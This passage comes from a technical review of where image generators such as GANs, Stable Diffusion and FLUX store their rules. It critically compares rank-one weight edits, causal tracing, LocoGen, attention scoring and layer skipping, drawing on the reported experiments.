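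| One layer, chosen directions, direct search for Λ | 80.0% | 0.10 | 59.4% | 0.13 |
| One layer, all its weights | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| All layers | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

Restricting the edit to one layer did little to limit the damage, which fell from 0.36 to 0.29 for spires and rose for trees. Also restricting the direction reduced the damage much more. Similarly, in the smile edit, changing all the weights of one layer produced smiles in 90.9% of faces but caused damage of 0.30, compared with 0.04 for the edit with a restricted direction. Even with the layer and directions fixed, the two ways of searching for Λ differed in damage by a factor of four or five on the domes. A researcher comparing layers could easily mistake such a difference for a difference in where the rule is.

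The success figure for spires is probably too high. The labelling network has no separate class for spires, so a dome pixel counts as changed once the network labels it "building", even if the edit produced an ordinary flat roof. When people compared the edited pictures with others for realism, they preferred those from the fully retrained generator in only 27.1% of comparisons, but preferred the unedited pictures in 63.8%, so adding spires reduced realism somewhat.

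These results give some support to localisation within a layer. The direction d is derived from the places the user marks, before any editing begins, and edits confined to d did better than unrestricted edits to the same layer. But the confined edits could also adjust fewer numbers. A fairer control would be an equally narrow edit in a different direction, which the paper doesn't report.

The watermark test compared this kind of edit with switching off units. Of 1,000 pictures from the unedited generator, 64 had visible watermark text in the middle and 26 had it at the bottom. Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten pictures and ranked the units by how closely each one matched the marked text.

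| Treatment | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units off | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

The rank-one edit took its direction from the same ten pictures and its target from one case where switching off 30 units had removed a watermark. The edit worked better than switching off the units. That makes sense, because those units did carry the watermark, but switching them off also removed what they contributed to walls and trees, whereas a rank-one edit responds to a particular combination of units.

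### Reversing the link between windows and reflections

Bau and colleagues edited only one relation between distant parts of a picture, which was reflections. They used a Progressive GAN with 15 convolutional layers, trained on kitchens. They made two versions of each of 15 kitchens, one with the window units forced on and one with them switched off, so the versions differed only in the presence of bright windows and its effects. A person then marked the areas far from the windows where the reflected light differed.

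The researchers adjusted a layer's weights to reverse the model's rule in the marked areas, making them dark when there was a window and bright when there was none. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated change with the closest rank-one matrix, found by singular value decomposition. They did this separately for each layer and kept layer 6, where the remaining error was lowest.

After the edit, adding a window to the kitchens shown makes the table duller, and removing one makes it shinier. Antonio Torralba, the paper's senior author, says in MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* that this suggests associations can be "not only located but reversed". The pictures are good evidence that a reversal is possible, but the paper doesn't report how often it works in new kitchens or how much else changes. The dome edits are measured much better but are less relevant to structural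 rules.

The claim that the rule was located is harder to support. Layer 6 counts as the rule's location because it was the easiest layer to edit, so the successful edit doesn't independently confirm the location. The paper also doesn't report the errors for the other layers, and the error for layer 6 may have been only slightly lower than those for its neighbours. In the invented network from the beginning, this procedure would pick layer e, which contributed nothing until someone changed its weights. Similarly, the kitchen generator's original link between windows and shine might still be intact, with layer 6 now adding a stronger signal in the opposite direction.

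The pairs also limit what the search could find. The researchers changed nothing before the layer with the window units, so the two versions of a kitchen have identical activations up to that layer. No edit to an earlier layer can make it respond differently to the two versions. In ordinary kitchens, an earlier layer might set the windows and the lighting together, and this test would miss its role.

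This time the optimisation could use any direction that reversed the reflections in the 15 pairs, rather than one computed from C⁻¹k∗, so the experiment doesn't test whether the memory formula can find a structural rule. It shows that a single direction in one layer is enough to reverse one, which is surprising for an effect that extends across a room. Information about the window presumably passes from position to position through several layers, so an edit may only need to change it in one of them.

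### How the other layers were chosen

For the remaining edits, the choice of layer had little to do with the rule being edited. The memory view works best where the later layers can draw each position's features without using neighbouring positions. To test where this holds, Bau and colleagues took a patch of features from a layer, set everything around it to zero and let the later layers draw it. They used FID to compare the resulting patches with patches of the same size cut from complete pictures. The two sets were most alike for layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and from layer 4 onwards in the Progressive GAN. The dome edits used the seventh convolutional layer of StyleGAN2, and the smile edit used the ninth.

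This measure gives each layer one score for all rules, so it can't show that domes are handled in one layer and smiles in another. It may even give low scores to the layers that hold structural rules, because a layer scores well if neighbouring patches are independent of each other, while a structural rule makes parts of the picture depend on each other. In both generators, the early, coarse layers, which can most easily coordinate distant parts, scored worst. That may not matter for replacing a dome, which is a local change, but editing the overall arrangement of a room might well require the layers that this measure rules out.

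In *CreativeGAN*, Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari (2021) applied the method more directly to a StyleGAN2 trained to draw bicycles. They found unusual frames and handles among the generated bicycles and edited the generator to draw them more often. They chose layer 6 for frames and layer 8 for handles based on how the results looked.

New handles appeared with little change to the rest of the bicycle. New frames often distorted the wheels slightly, and one very unusual frame led to bicycles with distorted frames or missing saddles. Rashad and colleagues attribute this to the generator not representing frames separately from wheels. A simpler possible explanation is that a frame has to fit the wheels, saddle and handles, while handles touch little else. If so, how much the rest of the bicycle changes depends on the number of structural rules involving the edited part, as well as on the layer.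 Rashad and colleagues didn't measure the damage, however. Their numerical scores measure novelty, which distortions and missing parts can also increase.

### Changing shapes

Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022), in *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, extended the approach from replacing objects to changing their shapes. The user drags points on a few generated pictures, for example to stretch a cat's ears, and the computer warps each picture accordingly. The computer then adjusts the generator's weights so that the random inputs that produced the original pictures now produce the warped ones.

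They tested eight such changes in StyleGAN3, a later design. Four edits changed cats, including edits that produced rabbit-like faces and cross-shaped noses, two changed horses, and two changed houses. Each edit had ten examples for training and five more for validation and testing. Most of the edits change the shape of a single part, so they are only indirect evidence about rules between parts.

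To help the edit generalise, Wang and colleagues gave the late layers, which mostly control colour and texture, new random inputs during training. This produced the same cat with different fur, and because the same warp still fitted, each example could generate unlimited variations for training. The table gives the perceptual distance between the generator's output and the intended warp, measured in the edited region of pictures held back from training. Lower is better.

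| Weights changed | Varied textures? | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | No | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| All layers | Yes | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| One layer | No | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| One layer | Yes | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| One layer, rank 50 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

With varied textures, changing all the weights worked slightly better than changing one layer and did no more damage, with distances outside the edited region of 0.06 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the rank-50 edit. In the 2020 results, changing all the weights was less effective on the domes and far more damaging than a restricted edit to one layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that varied examples remove the need to restrict the edit to fewer weights. The restricted edit's earlier advantage may therefore have come largely from preventing the generator from memorising a few examples.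 If so, restricting the edit to some other set of weights might have prevented this too, and the 2020 results would not show that the chosen layer was the right place to edit.

They chose the layer by trying the edit and checking the results on the validation examples. In all three generators, the second convolutional layer worked best for coarse changes, such as a rabbit-shaped face or ground that bulges upwards, and the ninth for parts such as ears, noses and roofs. Edits to colour used later layers, from the eleventh to the fifteenth. Yang and colleagues found much the same order, from layout through objects to colour, when they changed the random input to different layers of an earlier StyleGAN. So a rough location found without changing any weights can give some indication of whether an edit will work in early, middle or late layers. However, the agreement concerns shapes and colours,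 and is too coarse to choose between neighbouring layers.

The idea that each rule is stored as a single memory entry did not carry over well. Rank-one and rank-five edits did not produce sharp changes to cats' ears, and results kept improving up to a rank of around 50. Wang and colleagues also tested the original rewriting method on the same tasks. On cats, it scored 0.53 in the edited region, against 0.30 for their method (lower is better), and raising its rank from 1 to 50 didn't help. They attribute the failure to the original method's objective, which suits copying and pasting. A poor result from one kind of edit therefore doesn't show that the layer is wrong.

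### Rules that resisted editing

The clearest structural rule in Wang and colleagues' 2022 experiments is the symmetry of a cat's ears, which they could not break. They gave the cat generator ten examples in which only the left ear was warped, and the edited generator failed to learn the change. When they hid the right half of every training picture, so that the edit used no information about right ears, both ears changed shape. They conclude that the generator has a bias towards symmetry.

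The formula for overlap may explain why. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so it can treat the two ears differently only if their keys differ. If the left and right ears have nearly the same key, their overlap is close to 1, and any edit to one will also change the other. The layer would then hold the shape of an ear but no separate entry for the rule that the ears must match. They would match because the layer uses the same entry for both. To make them differ, an editor would first have to change an earlier layer so that it gives the two ears different keys. This is only a conjecture, since the paper doesn't compare the keys.

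Two other attempts failed. When Wang and colleagues tried to make house windows hourglass-shaped, only a few changed, perhaps because windows vary too much in style and shape. They also tried to add star-shaped stickers to cats' foreheads, but the stickers were blurry, though in the right place.

A door in the sky, the example that had suggested to David Bau that generators contain rules, was also hard to produce by editing. In his talk, Bau describes an edit with a patch of sky above a rooftop as the key and a door as the new value, and calls it "a difficult case". The paper gives no results for it. MIT News reports that some of the researchers' attempted changes failed and that some rules appeared to be "edit-proof", but does not say which. The difficulty would make sense if the edit only made the chosen layer output door features in the sky, since turning on door units there had also produced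 no door.

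## What does causal tracing find in a diffusion model?

In the reflection experiment, Bau and colleagues had to try an edit at every layer to find the best one. Causal tracing scores every layer without changing any weights, so it could in principle show where to edit before anyone tries an edit. In 2023, Basu and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion v1.4, searching the U-Net and the text encoder separately.

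### Three runs and a score

Causal tracing compares the clean, corrupted and restored runs described earlier. With the caption "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the noise goes into the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", the vectors that enter the text encoder. The restoration of layer i applies at every denoising step t:

aᵢ(t) in the restored run = aᵢ(t) in the clean run.

All the other layers compute as usual from whatever reaches them. At each step Stable Diffusion makes one prediction of the noise with the prompt c and one without it, and combines them:

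ε̂ = ε(zₜ, c, t) + g × (ε(zₜ, c, t) − ε(zₜ, t)),

where zₜ is the noisy latent and g controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. The restored run uses the same formula with the restored network. Since the output of each step is the input to the next, the effects of restoring a layer accumulate over the whole series.

The indirect effect of layer i measures how much its restoration changes the match between the picture x and the original caption:

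IEᵢ = |CLIP(x restored, c) − CLIP(x corrupted, c)|,

averaged over many captions. The effect is indirect because the prompt stays corrupted, so its original content can return only through the restored layer. The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer is under test, so Basu and colleagues drop the second term and simply use the CLIP score of the restored picture.

The two versions can rank layers differently. Suppose the corrupted picture scores 0.20, restoring one layer raises the score to 0.27, and restoring another lowers it to 0.13. The formula gives both layers an effect of 0.07 because it ignores the sign of the change, while the simplified score ranks the first layer well above the second. The simplified score is the more sensible measure here, but its level depends on the captions, so it can't show whether style has stronger effects than colour.

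A CLIP score has no natural cut-off between success and failure, so Basu and colleagues set one using human ratings. For ten prompts per attribute, people judged whether each restored picture matched its caption. The researchers kept the layers whose pictures matched on all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP score over the ten, and used the lowest average as the threshold for that attribute. They then applied the threshold to a larger set of captions to decide which layers to call causal.

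For example, if three layers pass with averages of 0.29, 0.27 and 0.24, the threshold is 0.24. If the third layer had failed on a single prompt, the threshold would have been 0.27 and the final list might have been much shorter. So the exact number of causal layers is less reliable than a large difference in score between two layers.

### Many layers in the U-Net

The U-Net's 70 layers are 22 residual layers and 16 each of self-attention, cross-attention and feedforward layers. The feedforward layers process each position separately. Basu and colleagues found causal layers in many parts of the network, with more in the part that enlarges the grid than in the part that shrinks it or in the middle. In language models, by contrast, tracing had found causal layers in a few neighbouring layers. The causal layers in the U-Net also differed between attributes, as these examples show.

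| Attribute | Captions | A layer that restores it | A layer that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 168 | A residual layer in the second shrinking block | The first cross-attention layer |
| Style | 560 | The first self-attention layer | The last cross-attention layer of the shrinking half |
| Colour | 560 | A feedforward layer in the second shrinking block | The feedforward layer in the middle block |
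| Action | 56 | The cross-attention layer in the middle block | The last cross-attention layer of the shrinking half |

The middle cross-attention layer restores actions such as running or eating, so it is an exception to the paper's claim that cross-attention layers are not causally important.

Restoring the first self-attention layer brings the style back, but other layers must have turned the artist's name into a style. This makes the result hard to read as evidence that the first layer stores styles. That layer comes before every cross-attention layer, so no information from the prompt has reached it at the first denoising step. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, its activations at that step are identical in both, and restoring them changes nothing. From the second step onwards, the layer receives a latent that the words "Van Gogh" have influenced, so restoring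 its activations copies information about a picture that is already turning into a Van Gogh.

A further experiment supports this reading. Basu and colleagues replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. In the examples they show, restoring a residual layer in the second shrinking block still brought back the right objects. They conclude that some layers can bypass the prompt completely. That makes sense if the restored activations, which are copied in again at each step, already contain a rough version of the object.

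This would complicate a search for structural rules. Restoring a layer from a clean run of a sunny kitchen might bring back the shine on the table only because the half-finished picture in that run already had a shiny table. The layer need not help link the shine to the window.

### One state in the text encoder

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feedforward layer. Basu and colleagues traced these 24 layers one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, which in the example is the end of "Gogh", restored the picture. This was true for objects, style, colour and action, and they targeted this output in their edits. The larger text encoder of Stable Diffusion v2.1 gave the same result.

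This position may be partly explained by the fact that each token in the encoder receives information only from itself and the tokens before it, which makes the end of "Gogh" the first place where the full name is available. Restoring that token in an early layer leaves many layers for the name to reach the tokens after it, but by the later layers the noise has already reached them. The location might therefore reflect where the researchers inserted the noise as much as where the encoder stores its knowledge of Van Gogh. But the effect would then decline gradually from layer to layer, so this doesn't explain why there is no effect after the first self-attention layer.

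The text encoder is unlikely to hold structural rules in any case, because it never receives the picture. If the prompt "a kitchen" produces one room with a window and one without, the encoder's output is identical for both, so it can't be what makes the table shiny only in the room with the window. At most, it could hold associations between things the prompt mentions and things that usually accompany them.

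### The same test on other models

In 2024, Basu and colleagues repeated the tracing on other public models and did not find the single text-encoder state in the newer ones.

| Model | Text encoder | Single causal state in the encoder? | Causal layers in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | One CLIP encoder | Yes | Many |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | One larger CLIP encoder | Yes | Many |
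| SD-XL | Two CLIP encoders | No | About 5% of layers |
| DeepFloyd | T5, an encoder from a language model | No | No strong ones |

Basu and colleagues infer that the single state arises only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. The comparison covers only four models, so this is a reasonable guess rather than an established rule. Each exception has a plausible explanation. In SD-XL, restoring one encoder may leave noise from the other. In T5, every token exchanges information with the tokens on both sides. Basu and colleagues note, when explaining why their edits failed in DeepFloyd, that tokens after the subject also carry essential information about it.

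The findings for SD-XL's U-Net are less clear than the 5% figure suggests. The main text calls the distribution of causal layers "extremely sparse", but the appendix, discussing an example with a dog in a forest, calls it only "slightly sparse" compared with Stable Diffusion v2.1.

Causal tracing found no strong location in either part of DeepFloyd, but the model can draw a dog when asked for one, so the information must be somewhere in it. Causal tracing restores one layer at a time, so it fails when the picture needs several layers restored at once. In the invented kitchen network, the shine depended on max(b, c), so restoring either b or c was enough. If it depended on min(b, c) instead, restoring one while the other remained corrupted would not bring back the shine.

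Ablation has the opposite weakness: it misses both layers with max(b, c) but finds both with min(b, c). Finding no layers with causal tracing is therefore weak evidence that an attribute has no location, and even when tracing finds a few layers, it may miss other important ones.

### Viewpoint and count

Objects, style, colour and action are all things a caption names. Action comes closest to a structural rule, because a running dog needs legs that fit its body and the ground. But the CLIP score measures whether the picture looks like a running dog, so a dog with five legs might well score highly.

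In 2023, Basu and colleagues also wrote 96 captions about viewpoint, such as "a sofa from the back", and 96 about count, asking for two, four, six or eight objects in a room. They left both sets out of the main analysis, which was sensible because the unedited model often got them wrong. A layer from a clean run can't restore a correct count that the clean run never produced.

The appendix adds very little about viewpoint and count. It illustrates one causal state for viewpoint, without the layer-by-layer results given for the other attributes. The researchers did no tracing for count, and the appendix shows only images in which the unedited model drew the wrong number of objects. Both attributes might be traceable in better generators, but drawing the number of objects a prompt asks for would still be different from, for example, drawing as many lamps in a reflection as there are in the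 room.

Testing a structural rule would require changing both the corruption and the score. For the kitchen, a researcher could generate two versions of the same room, with and without a bright window, and copy activations from the first into the second only at the table's positions. The score would be the table's brightness, because CLIP can't score a shine that the caption doesn't mention. Copying only during the early steps would reduce the risk of transferring a shine already present in the clean run. Neither of Basu and colleagues' papers includes such a test, so their maps offer almost no guidance on where to edit a rule about light or position.

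### Tracing gender and race in diffusion transformers

Work on newer models has been slow to fill this gap. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) calls causal tracing in multimodal models still "relatively limited". In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers chose layers by how much the attention in each layer contributes to the picture instead of by restoring activations.

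*FairFlow* returned to copying activations in 2026, with FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. It studies stereotypes, such as a generator's tendency to draw one gender for a given occupation. A stereotype is closer to a structural rule than style is, because the prompt "a photo of a face of a nurse" doesn't mention gender. In the notation p(y|x), x is the occupation and y is the gender.

The researchers generate two pictures from the same noise, using prompts that name the same occupation but differ in gender or race. They call one the source and the other the target. In the source run, they replace one layer's output at the image positions with the output from the target run, but only during the early part of denoising, from t = 1.0 (pure noise) to t = 0.7. The layer's score is

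C(l) = 1 − LPIPS(patched picture, target picture),

where LPIPS is a measure of perceptual distance. A high score means that changing this one layer brought the source picture close to the target. Averaged over gender and race, the scores for FLUX.1-dev had clear peaks at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. For Stable Diffusion 3 the peaks were less distinct, and the researchers selected layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22.

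Both prompts state the gender or race, so the tracing finds layers through which a stated attribute reaches the picture. *FairFlow* presents this as an analysis of the root cause of stereotypes, but it doesn't test why the model depicts a particular gender when the prompt doesn't specify one. The same layers may be involved in both cases, but the rule p(y|x) could also depend on earlier processing of the occupation. LPIPS compares whole pictures, so a layer can also score well by making the background or pose more like the target's.

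The researchers then used the located layers to reduce the stereotypes. They added a learned vector to the activations at those layers, again only in the early steps, and left the weights unchanged. They also tried other layers, so this is a rare test of whether tracing predicts where an intervention works. In the table, a fairness of 1 means that all groups appear equally often, and 0 means that only one appears. For two genders, 0.6 corresponds to a 70:30 split. The last column is an automatic rating of image quality in the combined test.

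| Layers changed in Stable Diffusion 3 | Fairness: gender | Fairness: race | Fairness: both combined | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.749 |
| Located by tracing | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 | 0.670 |
| Random | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 | 0.743 |
| "Bottom" | 0.303 | 0.290 | 0.310 | 0.744 |

The located layers gave the best fairness in all three tests, which supports tracing. But random layers achieved 65% to 72% of the same improvement, so the choice of layer helped but was far from essential. In the combined test, the located layers also reduced image quality much more than the random layers did, and a stronger intervention at the random layers might have narrowed the fairness gap. In the separate gender and race tests, the quality scores differed by at most 0.01, so the located layers' advantage is more convincing there. It's unclear how much the "bottom"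 layers add to the comparison, because the term could mean either the earliest layers or those with the lowest tracing scores.

### Other interventions in FLUX models

Layer 18 of FLUX.1 also stands out in a test by Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. It is the last of 19 blocks that process text and image with separate weights, before 38 blocks that share them. When the researchers set the block's contribution to the image to zero, pictures no longer showed the requested hair curliness, facial expression or season, and the later blocks did not make up for the loss. The test used ablation rather than restoration and covered different attributes, so its agreement with *FairFlow* is encouraging. But both methods may have picked out a block that matters for almost everything in the prompt, which would make it a poor place for a narrow edit.

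Newer models also differ from Stable Diffusion v1 in that their text activations change while the picture forms. *FairFlow* found that, in Stable Diffusion 3, the text activations for a prompt that named an occupation but no gender or race soon moved towards those for the stereotyped prompt. Intervening only at the image positions shifted the text activations too, so influence must also run from image to text.

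Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, traced this kind of exchange in FLUX.2, which can take a reference picture along with the prompt. They copied activations at the text positions from one editing run to another with the same instruction but a different reference picture. The colour and style of the first reference carried over, but a person's identity did not. Blocking attention also indicated that colour and style depended on the text positions receiving information from the reference, while identity went directly from the reference to the new picture. An AI model judged the results.

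These experiments identify a route rather than a layer, which could matter for structural rules. In Stable Diffusion v1, the prompt's vectors stay fixed, so a depicted window can affect a distant table only through the image activations. In a model like FLUX.2, its influence might also pass through the text positions, so a search confined to the image positions, like *FairFlow*'s, could miss part of such a rule.

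In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace influence in finer detail. They approximate the feedforward layers of FLUX.1-schnell with networks whose features are easier to interpret, then pick one feature at one layer, position and denoising step and calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to it. They test these explanations by strengthening or suppressing features while the model generates a picture. Their case studies include spatial composition and counting errors, which are much closer to structural rules than styles and objects are.

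But the calculation covers only layers 0 to 15, so it leaves out layer 18 and all the later blocks. It also fixes the attention weights at their values for the picture under study. It could therefore show that a feature for a bright window contributes to a feature for a shiny table, but not why the table's position attends to the window, and the reason may be a large part of the rule.

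## Do other interventions point to the same layers?

Causal tracing corrupts the prompt for the whole network and then restores one layer. In 2024, Basu and colleagues also tried a method close to the reverse, which they call LocoGen. It gives a different prompt to a few cross-attention layers and leaves the original prompt in place for the rest of the U-Net. If this change alone removes Van Gogh's style from a picture of a house, the style must depend on the prompt those layers receive.

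### A different prompt for a few layers

Normally every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors, c. LocoGen leaves the weights unchanged and sends the vectors of a second prompt, c′, to a group of m adjacent layers at every denoising step, while the other layers still receive c. The second prompt leaves out or replaces the thing under study. It is "a painting" for a style, "dog" for Snoopy, and "Prince Charles" for "The British Monarch".

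The search tries every group of m neighbours and gives each one the score

a(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ CLIP(xᵢ(j), pᵢ),

where xᵢ(j) is the picture for prompt i when layers j to j + m − 1 receive c′. For objects and styles, pᵢ is the original prompt, and the lowest average identifies the controlling layers. For facts, pᵢ is the new prompt, and the highest average identifies them. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, which allow over 12 million different groups of five but only 66 groups of five neighbours. Searching only neighbours is therefore fast, but it can't find two distant layers that work together.

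Basu and colleagues looked for the smallest group size, m, at which some group of layers passes a threshold on the CLIP score. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, they started at layer 8, added one layer at a time, and found that the score for Van Gogh's style hardly changed beyond two layers. For the other models, they tried group sizes that covered about the same share of the network and settled on two to five layers. The table gives the layer at which each group begins.

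| Model | Objects | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt |

OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on pictures from another generator, Midjourney. Its locations match those of v1.5, so Basu and colleagues suggest that locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. But OpenJourney may have inherited the locations along with the weights. Stable Diffusion v2.1 has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder, and its locations are different, so the U-Net's architecture can't be the whole explanation.

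It isn't entirely clear where in the U-Net these layers are. One of the paper's figures shows 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion v1.5, but its appendix lists the key and value matrices separately, numbered from 0 to 31. If the layer numbers follow the figure, layers 6 and 7 are the last cross-attention layer of the shrinking half and the one in the middle block, and layers 8 and 9 are the first two of the enlarging half. If they follow the appendix, 6 and 7 are the two matrices of one layer in the shrinking half, and 8 and 9 are those of the next layer. Either way, these layers are not at the two ends of the U-Net, where the grids are largest, but someone who wanted to edit "layer 8" would need to check the code.

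In DeepFloyd, the group of layers for the British monarch begins at layer 6 and the group for the President of the United States at layer 12. Van Gogh's style also begins at 12, but Monet's begins at 16. The location in DeepFloyd therefore depends on the particular fact or style. Basu and colleagues report no such dependence in the other models, but their scores for those models are averages over prompts and could hide some variation.

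They also had five people compare 132 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with the altered prompt, from the four models other than DeepFloyd. The raters saw at least a slight change in the attribute (a rating above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5) 92.58% of the time. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 86.67% of the total for facts, 62.22% for objects and 37.50% for styles. The located layers seem to determine who appears in a picture much more completely than how it is painted, and some of the style probably enters through other layers.

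### How both findings can be right

These results seem to contradict earlier findings from causal tracing. In 2023, Basu and colleagues traced Stable Diffusion v1.4 and concluded that its cross-attention layers were not causally important. Yet in the closely related v1.5, changing the input to two such layers can remove an object or a style.

Both can be true because the tests measure different things. Causal tracing measures whether one layer's clean activations are enough to restore an attribute when the prompt is corrupted for the whole network. LocoGen measures whether the attribute survives when information about it is withheld from a few layers but still reaches all the others.

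Suppose each of 16 cross-attention layers adds some Van Gogh style to a picture, and the style becomes visible when the total reaches 8 units. Layers 8 and 9 add 3 units each and the other fourteen add 0.5 each, for a total of 13. A self-attention layer near the end passes on the total.

| Intervention | Total | Is the style visible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | yes |
| Layers 8 and 9 read "a painting" | 7 | no |
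| Layers 2 and 3 read "a painting" | 12 | yes |
| Noisy prompt, layer 8 restored | 3 | no |
| Noisy prompt, layers 8 and 9 restored | 6 | no |
| Noisy prompt, late self-attention layer restored | 13 | yes |

LocoGen would select layers 8 and 9, and causal tracing would select the self-attention layer. Among the layers that take the prompt as input, layers 8 and 9 contribute the most to the style, but not enough to produce it by themselves. The self-attention layer does not take the prompt as input, but it can restore the style alone because its activations already contain what all the others added.

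This fits the 2023 experiment in which restoring a residual layer brought back the right objects even though the later cross-attention layers received only noise.

The tests also differ in how they remove the prompt. Adding noise removes information, whereas LocoGen substitutes another prompt, "a painting". A group of layers might therefore do well in LocoGen because a new prompt there easily overrides the rest, not because the style normally enters there. That may not matter to someone who plans to edit the key and value matrices, since such an edit also changes what the layers take from the prompt.

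LocoGen has a more serious limitation for structural rules. A researcher could replace "a kitchen with a large window" with "a kitchen without windows" in a few layers to find where the window enters. The shine on the table would presumably disappear along with the window, but this would not locate the link between them, which may well lie in self-attention or convolutional layers, where LocoGen doesn't intervene. It would be more informative to find a group of layers where the new prompt removed the shine but left the window in place. Basu and colleagues didn't look for this kind of result.

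### Scoring attention in diffusion transformers

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* extends the search to three models without a U-Net: PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, FLUX, which has 57, and SANA, which has 10. The researchers score the blocks during ordinary runs, without changing anything. In a given block, the contribution of word j to image position i is

cont(i, j) = ‖Σₕ aₕ(i, j) vₕ(j) Wₕ‖.

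Here aₕ(i, j) is the attention weight in head h, vₕ(j) is the word's value vector, and Wₕ is the matrix that converts the head's result into a change at the image position. The double bars denote the resulting vector's length. Attention weights alone can be misleading, because a word with a weight of 0.5 and a converted value of length 2 contributes 1, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a converted value of length 20 contributes 2. The formula also adds up the heads before measuring the length, so two heads pushing in opposite directions cancel out.

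For the words that name a concept, the researchers average this number over image positions, prompts and random starting points. They then rank the blocks and test the top K by giving them a neutral prompt. If the original prompt is "the Batman walking through a desert", those blocks receive "a character walking through a desert" instead. The test closely resembles LocoGen, except that the K blocks needn't be adjacent. The concepts are 1,108 artists' styles, 31 copyrighted characters, 50 kinds of violent or sexual content, 30 celebrities, 20 places and 40 animals.

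In SANA, the same few blocks kept appearing among the top 40% for different concepts, while in PixArt-α the selected blocks varied more, though some still stood out. SANA has only ten blocks, so each presumably does a larger share of the computation, which could explain some of the difference.

The effect also depended on the kind of concept. In FLUX, giving the top blocks a neutral prompt removed characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than animals, as measured with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. For copyrighted characters, altering two of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score.

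In PixArt-α, the number of blocks needed to remove an artist's style varied widely. Four were enough for about 80% of the artists, but Picasso's style usually took six to eight, and Van Gogh's took about 12 of the model's 28. The researchers grouped artists by the number of blocks required and asked GPT-4o whether the groups had anything in common. It associated abstract, simple styles with few blocks and detailed, textured ones with many. This is weak evidence, because a language model can probably find a pattern in almost any list of painters. The pattern does fit the examples, though, since James Turrell and Patrick Caulfield need few blocks, while Monet and Van Gogh need many.

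Twelve of 28 blocks is a much larger share than the two of 16 cross-attention layers that Basu and colleagues selected for Van Gogh in Stable Diffusion v1.5. Part of the gap may come from how success was measured. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* uses CSD, a measure of style similarity, and counts a style as removed only when the picture differs from the original about as much as if the prompt had never mentioned the artist. LocoGen's two layers might not have been enough by that standard either, since few raters thought a style was largely gone.

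An attention score is an observation, so it could easily fail to predict what an intervention does. To check this in PixArt-α with K = 6, the researchers gave the neutral prompt to each run of six adjacent blocks in turn, including runs that wrap around from the last block to the first, and kept the run with the largest effect.

| Blocks given the neutral prompt | CLIP score | Similarity of style (CSD) |
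|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2255 | 0.8481 |
| Best six adjacent blocks, found by trying all 28 runs | 0.2023 | 0.7669 |
| Six blocks with the highest attention scores | 0.2061 | 0.7781 |

Choosing blocks by attention score achieved 84% of the best run's effect on the CLIP score and 86% of its effect on style, with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. This is encouraging, but the highest-scoring blocks were not the best set. The exhaustive search did better even though it could choose only neighbouring blocks, while the attention method could choose any six. The comparison also doesn't include six random blocks, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from choosing the right blocks and how much from altering any six of the 28.

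In a model like FLUX, where text and image share attention layers, the score's formula could also measure how much the window's position contributes to the table's position in each block. That would come much closer to locating a structural rule, but the paper applies the formula only to words in the prompt.

### Skipping whole layers

A cruder intervention is to leave out an entire layer. Each block in a diffusion transformer adds its result to its input, so an experimenter can skip it by passing the input straight on. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, did this for every layer of FLUX, using 64 varied prompts. They wanted to know which layers to use when carrying features over from one picture to another. The vitality of layer ℓ is

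vitality(ℓ) = 1 − (1/k) Σ d(M(s, p), M₋ℓ(s, p)),

where M(s, p) is the normal picture for prompt p and random seed s, M₋ℓ(s, p) is the picture without layer ℓ, d is their similarity according to the image-recognition network DINOv2, and the sum runs over k = 64 pictures. Layers above a threshold count as vital.

In the supplement to the published version, Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) list ten vital layers among the 57 in FLUX.1-dev: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. Without layer 0 the model produces only noise. Skipping layer 18 changes the overall structure and the identity of the subject, and skipping layer 56 changes texture and fine detail. Skipping layer 5 or 52 makes little difference.

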